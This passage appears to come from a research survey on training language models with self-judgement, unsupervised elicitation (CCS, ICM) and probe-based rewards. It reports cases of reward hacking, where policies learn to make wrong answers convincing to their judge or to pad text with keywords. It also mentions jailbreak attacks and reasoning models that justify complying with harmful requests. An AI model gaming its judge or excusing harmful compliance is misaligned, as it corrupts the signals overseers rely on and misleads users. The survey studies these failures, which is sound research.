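The researchers trained Llama 2 70B on data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that people had written and ranked. They first trained it on 3,200 highly ranked answers. They also trained it to judge answers, using 1,630 examples with scores and justifications written by an earlier version of the model. They kept only the examples that agreed with the human rankings.

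With the judging prompt, the model gives an answer one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. Agreement with human rankings depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with humans on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using another that described five levels of quality.

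In each later round, a fixed chat model made up new requests. The model in training wrote four answers to each and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, unless they tied. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, the preference method that also served as a baseline for SIRL. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, DPO minimises

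loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(policy(w)/reference(w)) − ln(policy(l)/reference(l))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy favours the winner over the loser more strongly than the reference model does.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
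| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Round 1 used only the seed data, so any gains from self-judgement appear in rounds 2 and 3. The wins come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 requests, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

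The model's judging improved by three points over the last two rounds, although it received no new examples of judging. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance could explain some of that gain. Most of the measured improvement came from the seed examples, which had been filtered using human rankings and raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

Self-judgement did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helps a model use what it already knows. Answers also became more than twice as long, which may have inflated the win rate because language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The researchers, who ran three rounds in a single setting and did no safety evaluation, called their results preliminary.

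### Why the gains slow down

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of preference training on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and finally 19.7%. Corrected for answer length, the win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%, so longer answers account for little of the improvement.

Over the same rounds, the difference in quality between winning and losing answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, according to scores from GPT-4o-mini. Both answers come from the current model, so as the model improves, even its worst answer becomes fairly good. This weakens training with DPO, where each update is proportional to the difference between two gradients:

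gradient of ln policy(w) − gradient of ln policy(l)

If the winning and losing answers are nearly the same, their gradients nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers.

The judge is also less reliable when the answers are closer in quality. Suppose one answer is one point better than another, and the judge's score for each contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of half a point. The judge will prefer the better answer about 92% of the time. If the difference shrinks to a ninth of a point, this falls to about 56%.

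To fix this, Wang and colleagues take the losing answer from the original model whenever that model wrote a worse one. They also train a temporary next version of the model and use its best answer as the winner if it scores higher. With roughly the same computation, two rounds of this method reached a win rate of 29.4%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the original model's losing answers, since using them without the temporary model gave 29.1% after four rounds.

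The remedy extends the gains without improving the judge, but how much it helps depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-70B, it raised the best win rate only from 32.9% to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues describe the original method as collapsing, but over the period they tested, its gains slowed and its win rate was still rising in the fourth round.

### Answers that convince the judge

A judge's mild preference for its own responses does little harm in a single comparison, but training can exploit it over thousands of comparisons.

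Optimization can exploit a judge's other preferences in the same way, even when the judge is a separate model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the program had the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. Scores rose, although the passage added nothing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to predict how a software environment will respond, warns that a model can raise its score by praising its own predictions.

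Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judgement on grade-school mathematics. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem and accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained the model with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

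The wrong answers had become more convincing. Those the judge accepted were shorter on average than before and cleanly laid out, so neither length nor clumsy tricks explain the result. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose slightly, and the judge did not become more lenient. The problem therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

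Zhou also had other models judge the same policy's answers, before and after the first round of training:

| Wrong answers accepted (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |

A model's preference for its own work can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma was even more lenient than the model that wrote the answers. The judges made many of the same errors, so requiring Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones in this run. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

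The experiment was designed to produce many wrong answers. Zhou made the policy answer in a rigid format with its reasoning switched off, which is why its accuracy was so low. With normal reasoning, it solved about 84% of problems, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points after training. A simple identity explains the difference:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

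The overestimate can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. It can reach 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 16 for one that is right 84% of the time. Self-judgement can thus be exploited most on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also where a substitute for human labels would be most useful.

When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the failure occurred in three runs, where acceptance rose but accuracy did not improve. Acceptance did not rise in the other two.

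### Improving the judge

Some researchers train the model to judge answers as well as write them. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgements, and reports that this improves agreement in judging. The paper also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. Its own method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

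Consistency is another possible safeguard. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies it to the different reward signals within one model, and other work makes reward models more consistent during self-rewarding training. Such checks can catch scattered errors but not an error that every signal shares, which is why Zhou's panel failed.

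A separate judge helps if it is good enough. Wang and colleagues replaced self-judgement with AutoJ, a model built for evaluation. The 6-billion-parameter version gave about the same results as self-judgement, but the 13-billion-parameter version led to clearly better models, with both the original method and their own. In this test, using a separate judge brought little benefit by itself.

Letting the judge reason before it gives a score may also help. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that don't reason learned to exploit them severely. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned rising scores from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that the researchers used as their gold standard. These scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers attribute to the policies finding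 effective ways to earn high rewards. The rising scores don't establish that the answers got better, because gpt-oss-120b also supplied the preference labels used to train the smaller judges. The policies may have found a style that both gpt-oss-120b and the smaller judges score highly.

Zhou's own fix is to have the judge write down an answer before comparing it with the proposed one. With this change, Qwen3-4B accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. When it was merely told to recalculate the answer, it still accepted 71.9%. Apparently, the judge could solve the problems, but the proposed answer had influenced its verdicts.

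In a stricter version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, then accepts that answer only if it exactly matches the judge's own. The judge can accept a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. When this version served as the training reward, wrong acceptances stayed at or near zero and scores were no longer inflated, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

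Having the judge write its own solution first also requires a capable judge and an answer that a program can match. On programming problems, this step made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong, but it helped the larger judges. The method has no obvious equivalent for essays, since two good essays need not match.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

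In safety training, judging seems to be easier than answering. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, asked models whether disguised requests were harmful and separately tested how the models responded to them. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 100% of the harmful requests hidden by a jailbreak that wraps them in layers of fiction, but resisted only 34% of them. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% of the requests disguised by another method and resisted 8%.

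Their defence, SAGE, closes much of this gap without training. It adds instructions for the model to look for harmful content, break complicated tasks into parts and then either refuse with an explanation or help. Across seven kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 57% to 1% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88% to 91%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75% to 72%. The added instructions evidently did not cause widespread refusals of ordinary questions, but these questions are a weak test of over-refusal because they don't resemble harmful requests.

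SAGE's tests are better evidence than SIRL's entropy gap that models know more than their behaviour shows, because the model in those tests answered a direct question about harm. SIRL's entropy gap could come from a stock sentence.

Models may be much worse at judging their own answers than at judging requests. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, whether each of a set of answers to jailbreak prompts was safe. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.6, not far above the 63.8 for random guessing. After conventional training on safe answers, it resisted more attacks, but its F1 score fell to 59.3.

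This does not contradict SAGE's results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested different models, which had little safety training, and asked about answers instead of requests. Answers may be harder to judge than requests, because an answer can look cautious while giving away something dangerous. But the result does mean a model can become safer while remaining a poor judge of safety.

The SInternal method trains a model only to judge its own answers. The model writes eight answers to each of several thousand harmful and harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 then analyses selected answers against a list of harms and labels each one safe or unsafe. The model learns to reproduce about 6,000 of these analyses and verdicts. An optional second stage adds reinforcement learning, with a safety reward from Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content.

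| 14-billion-parameter model (%) | Before | Trained on safe answers | SInternal | SInternal, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 44.4 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Successful attacks, Fortress | 52.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| Successful attacks, HCoT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 95.6 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 |

Training the model to judge its own answers made those answers safer, even though it was not trained to give safe ones. The model also answered slightly more of the XSTest requests that sound alarming but are harmless, though the two smaller models answered slightly fewer after the first stage. Reinforcement learning alone reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 4.4%, and starting with SInternal lowered it further. HCoT, an attack that plants misleading reasoning, still succeeded more than half the time.

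SInternal replaced human labels with labels from AI systems other than the model being trained. Claude wrote the verdicts, Qwen3Guard supplied the safety reward, and a third company's safety model scored the harmful-request tests. The paper is therefore not evidence that an internal signal can replace human labels. Its 14-billion-parameter model later scored 89.3 as a judge, but Claude also supplied the verdicts counted as correct in that test, so the score partly measures how well the model learned to match Claude's verdicts.

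The model did contribute the answers being judged, and using its own answers made it more resistant to jailbreaks. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from verdicts on its own answers, 13.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 19.6% when it learned from verdicts on another model's answers.

A model may correctly judge a request to be harmful and still not refuse it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that reasoning models classified 95 to 99% of harmful requests as unsafe but sometimes complied after producing a justification, such as the assumption that someone asking how to steal card details was a security professional.

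### When a verdict adds information

A judge's verdicts are useful for training only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In Zhou's figures, this gap shrank sharply after one round of training. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Since 21% of all answers were right, about 28% of the accepted ones were, so the verdicts added a little information. After the first round, it accepted 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. Only about 21% of accepted answers were then right, hardly better than picking answers at random.

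When the same judge had to solve each problem before seeing the proposed answer, it accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones. About 95% of the answers it accepted would then be right.

Judging was easier than writing here partly because only the judge could reason. Judging is also easier when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as in Countdown. The same may be true of disguised requests, where asking the model directly about harm helps it notice the harm. In all these cases, the judge can make different mistakes from the writer because it performs a different task.

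A judge that checks only whether an answer looks right provides less information, because training makes wrong answers look right too. A model's probability for its own answer is even less independent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) presents a theory of repeated self-rewarding, but its training procedure uses the current model's log-probability for a response as the reward. The theory therefore covers a confidence reward, which sharpens the model, and doesn't explain when a written verdict can correct the model.

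### What people still supplied

People had to tell the judge what to value, through principles, a five-point scale or a list of harms. They also needed human rankings to find out whether the instructions worked. Yuan and colleagues used such rankings to find that one judging prompt agreed with people more than twice as often as another. They relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training by comparing versions of the model saved every 200 steps.

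A few human labels may not be enough to check a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes how developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 code directories. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Developers therefore need to check a judge against human labels they haven't used to adjust it.

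Bai and colleagues still wanted people to supervise training, but they wanted a small amount of supervision to have as much effect as possible, which makes the choice of principles more important. They chose their own principles informally for research, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders revise them.

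## Finding what a model knows without labels

Zhou's judge accepted many wrong answers to problems it could solve, so a model's verdict may not reflect all the information it has. Some researchers try to recover that information without labels, which they call unsupervised elicitation. They look for the model's own view of which statements are true, or which of two responses is better, and developers can then train a model on that view.

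The approach would be most useful where people can't supply reliable labels. A model trained on a vast amount of text may contain knowledge that no single annotator has. The two best-known methods search for answers that are consistent with one another, so their value depends on what consistency can establish.

### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The model processes both texts, and a program records its activations at the last token of each.

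The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove this difference, the program subtracts each set's average from the activations in that set. It then trains a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

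If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities for the two texts, the loss for one question is

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
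|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on the test questions both ways, which requires the correct answers, and reported the higher figure. They also describe a way to identify the "Yes" group without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined with "and".

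CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of the answers positive. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a lot of information that CCS missed.

In a more telling test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. For this model at least, the activations still carried the right answers when the output had become less reliable.

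### Other features that pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency condition. Burns and colleagues had expected few features other than truth to satisfy it. A probe could, for example, track whether a question mentions a dog. It would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the question mentions one, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, although the probe's output has nothing to do with the right answers.

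The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe. CCS could find one only if the activations represented the combination of the property and the answer. A signal for "dog" alone wouldn't be enough, because the dog appears in both texts and the signal would raise both probabilities together. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest that activations often do represent such combinations.

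In the first two experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the first, the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. They tested CCS along with two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters. The accuracy of all three methods at classifying the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

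A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose opinion of each review the researchers chose at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word after "Alice thinks". A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt stated Alice's opinion more emphatically.

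Another test asked for the topic of a text without stating Alice's opinion on it. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. These probes did relatively well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers here.

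Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still represented the right answers, and the unlabelled methods picked out something more prominent. The CCS loss may not add much, since CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, even though PCA, unlike CCS, ignores consistency between a statement and its negation.

Burns argued in 2022 that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the one that represents its knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency rules.

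### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset so that the model can predict each label from all the others. This requires more than consistency between a statement and its negation. ICM uses the model's output probabilities and needs no probe.

The score for a set of labels is

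U = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

where x_i is an example, y_i is its label and P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if all the labels seem to follow the same rule. The contradictions come from simple logic. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and response A can't be both better and worse than response B.

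Suppose the model gives each of the four labels in a set a probability of 0.9. The logarithms add up to −0.42, and with α = 50, the starting value in the experiments, they contribute −21 to the score. At 0.6 each, they contribute −102. A contradiction lowers the score by only 2 points, because the formula counts each pair in both orders, and raising one label's probability from 0.50 to 0.52 would offset this. This helps explain why maximising the score left many contradictions, which the program has to repair separately.

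The contradiction rules still matter because, without them, the program can get a high score by giving every example the same label, which makes the labels very predictable. This almost always happened on the Alpaca dataset when the researchers removed the rules.

#### The search

Every additional example doubles the number of possible labellings, so the program can't try them all. It starts by labelling a few examples at random, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labelled examples. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the program scores every consistent way of labelling the two examples and keeps the highest-scoring one.

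A new set of labels replaces the old one if it has a higher score. If its score is lower by d, the program still accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls. For example, the program has a 61% chance of accepting a 5-point drop at the first step and about a 1% chance at step 2,560. Accepting some drops early on lets the search escape from poor sets of labels.

The program can also relabel earlier examples. When the researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

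After the search, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on the labels. In this basic version, the labels stay fixed during fine-tuning, so any mistakes in them remain, but the model can't raise its reward by becoming more confident, as it can with Intuitor.

### Comparisons with human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. The model had to judge solutions to GSM8K problems, identify true answers to TruthfulQA questions (which often invite common misconceptions), choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses in Alpaca, and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. They used Llama models and compared ICM with CCS and with labels from people, the datasets' answer keys and GPT-4o.

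| Accuracy (%) | ICM | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not reported |

The reference labels are correct answers on three tasks and individual human judgements on Alpaca. Training with ICM came within about a point of training on the correct answers and did better than training on the human judgements. The Alpaca test used the majority view of four people, so the ICM-trained model agreed better with people's collective judgement than the model trained on single opinions did.

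Five human annotators guessed bloggers' gender from their posts with about 60% accuracy, while ICM reached 80%. Wen and colleagues chose this task to study an ability in which models surpass people, not because they wanted models to guess gender. The result shows that a method can draw more out of a model than human labellers know, though the researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

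A control experiment ruled out the explanation that models learn equally well from any mostly correct labels. It used correct labels with enough random errors added to match the accuracy of ICM's. These labels worked substantially worse than ICM's, perhaps because ICM's mistakes were easier for the model to fit into a single rule.

#### An assistant without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant. They took prompts and responses from the data Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku and removed the human preferences. ICM labelled 6,000 comparisons according to which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest of the nearly 400,000 examples, and then trained a final reward model on those examples.

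This model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. The researchers then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, according to the reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both assistants were far worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and beat the human-supervised one 92% of the time. The result therefore shows that ICM's labels can compete with human labels in a short training run, but not that they could replace human labels in making a finished product.

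Experiments in a revised version of the paper were less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 comparisons, reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better when trained on ICM labels than on human ones. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4, human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Those labels evidently supplied something that ICM hadn't drawn out of the model.

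### A preference for the sun

ICM can find only concepts that already stand out in how the model interprets the task. To demonstrate this limit, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked for the better poem without stating this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

No method could infer such an arbitrary preference from the question alone. But the labels may still have been coherent. If the model ranked the poems by rhythm and imagery, for example, its labels could predict one another well without contradictions, and the score would not have shown that it was measuring the wrong thing.

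The basic version also can't handle long examples, because the model has to read many at once. Wen and colleagues later avoided this problem by dividing the data into parts, fine-tuning a model on all but one part, and using it to relabel the remaining part.

### Replications and harder tests

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods can achieve most of ICM's gains. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples show the model what kind of task it faces and how to respond. Part of ICM's improvement may therefore come from teaching the model how to respond, like the early gains from confidence rewards, which taught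 models to put answers in a box.

Bootstrapping, a better method, uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. With a rule that removed contradictions, it closed 83 to 100% of the gap. The most distinctive part of ICM, optimising mutual predictability directly, may therefore be unnecessary on these datasets.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, even though its developers confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

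They also found that answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule used the dataset's correct labels to decide which answers had to receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule required the program to mark them all true or all false. That choice is easy because only one city can be the biggest.

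The leak matters because TruthfulQA was the closest Wen and colleagues came to testing whether ICM can pick true answers over popular mistakes. The 90.9% in the table would be good evidence that it can, but nobody knows how much of that score comes from the leak.

More data widened the gap between training with unsupervised methods and training on correct labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, models trained on correct labels gained about ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50 to 55%. Large labelled datasets probably teach a model new things, which elicitation can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

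#### When something else is more prominent

Several of the same researchers then built datasets meant to resemble the conditions in which people would need unsupervised elicitation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and other methods on these datasets. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

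In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Irrelevant features evidently lower accuracy more when they are more salient to the model.

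Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. The two sets of labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about politics, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt was about factual correctness, almost every method's predictions still matched the political labels better. Only combinations of many PCA probes avoided this. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge to judge many of these statements, but that doesn't explain why the predictions matched the political labels.

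Bootstrapping did better on comments from news sites. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments. Most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness, while bootstrapping mainly tracked explicitness. It had failed on the political statements, though, so success on one dataset is little evidence that it will work on another.

Rare dangers pose another problem. Someone who wants to detect malicious computer commands will probably have mostly safe examples. If all the examples are safe, every text that calls a command suspicious is false and every text that calls one safe is true. Subtracting the average of each set can then remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the words "suspicious" and "safe".

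Canavan and colleagues scored the methods by the chance that a safe sequence of commands would rank above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on a separate set of easy, labelled questions reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. But imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On GSM8K, CCS worked as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right.

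The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, hoping for extreme scores on the mathematics and middling scores on the opinions. In every case, the scores for opinions were spread almost as widely as those for mathematics.

Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled questions to CCS, helped in some tests but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed another remedy, which groups similar pairs of texts and subtracts the averages within each group. In the banana experiment, this could remove the effect of the added word if the pairs were grouped by that word. Canavan and colleagues tried the method on some of their data and did not think it changed their conclusions.

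### What coherence can show

If the labels a model gives to thousands of examples predict one another, the model is probably using some rule to tell the examples apart rather than guessing. But the labels can be coherent and still be false. Suppose a model has learned from its training text what both astronomers and astrologers say about the planets. Labels based on astrology would also predict one another, and they needn't contain contradictions, because an astrologer doesn't claim that a statement and its opposite are both true.

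Coherence also can't show that the model has answered the question people meant to ask. In the PolitiFact test, researchers asked about facts but mostly got predictions about politics. They could recognise the mistake because they had labels for both.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to trust coherent answers. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats it as a preference for simpler explanations, with simplicity measured by the pretrained model. The paper argues that this model is the best practical choice because it has learned from the largest available sample of text. However, that text also contains people's mistakes, and if a mistake is common enough, labels that follow it could be simpler under the model than the correct ones. The paper describes the complete training process as semi-supervised.

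People may not agree on what counts as a correct label for a moral question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to three moral benchmarks, partly because competing moral frameworks and widespread biases make correct answers hard to construct. A coherent set of labels could reveal a moral view in a pretrained model, and a high benchmark score would mean this view matches the benchmark's. Neither result would show that people should train an assistant on that view.

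### What people still supplied

For CCS, people wrote the questions and prompts and used correct answers to decide which side of the probe meant "true". Burns and colleagues also balanced the datasets so that each answer was right equally often, a balance they couldn't have checked without labels.

People wrote ICM's task descriptions and its rules for contradictions. On TruthfulQA, those rules depended on the correct labels. The assistant's training data also came from prompts and responses that Anthropic had already collected, so people had influenced which behaviours the model would compare, even though their preferences had been removed.

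Researchers also needed correct labels to discover when the methods failed. Shrivastava and colleagues saw label accuracy collapse on Alpaca, but without an answer key they would have had no fair way to stop the search at its best point. Canavan and colleagues warn that if a method were used to detect, for example, illegal AI behaviour that people wouldn't notice, it could fail without anyone knowing until it caused a catastrophe.

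Wen and colleagues still give people a role in alignment. They suggest that people write the principles, that ICM label which responses follow them, and that people then check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended. This check becomes harder on the tasks where unsupervised elicitation would be most useful, and they suggest using AI to help people with it.

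## Probes on a model's activations as rewards

Methods that search a model's activations without labels often detect a more prominent feature instead of truth. Probes trained on correct labels did better in the same experiments, so some researchers collect labels once, train a probe on them, and use it to score as many responses as training requires.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, has developed this idea furthest. Its paper *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), which uses probe scores as rewards to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. RLFR cut hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B by 58% when the probes also kept running after training. How much human oversight this replaces depends on where the probes' training labels came from and whether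 the probes stay reliable once a model trains on their scores.

### From fact-checks to a reward

Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write long, detailed answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the verifiable claims and checked each one twice using web search. The researchers treated a claim as unclear if the two verdicts differed. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and the other 12% were unclear.

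Gemma could then maintain, retract or correct each unsupported claim. The prompt described the answer as a student's work in which a grader had flagged the claim as a possible error. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Its retractions succeeded more often, at 69%, because the model has to identify the mistake but doesn't need to know the right answer.

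The researchers used Gemini's verdicts to train four probes on Gemma's activations. The first finds the claims in a text by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. The second estimates the probability that a claim is unsupported. The third scores attempts to correct an error, and the fourth scores attempts to retract it.

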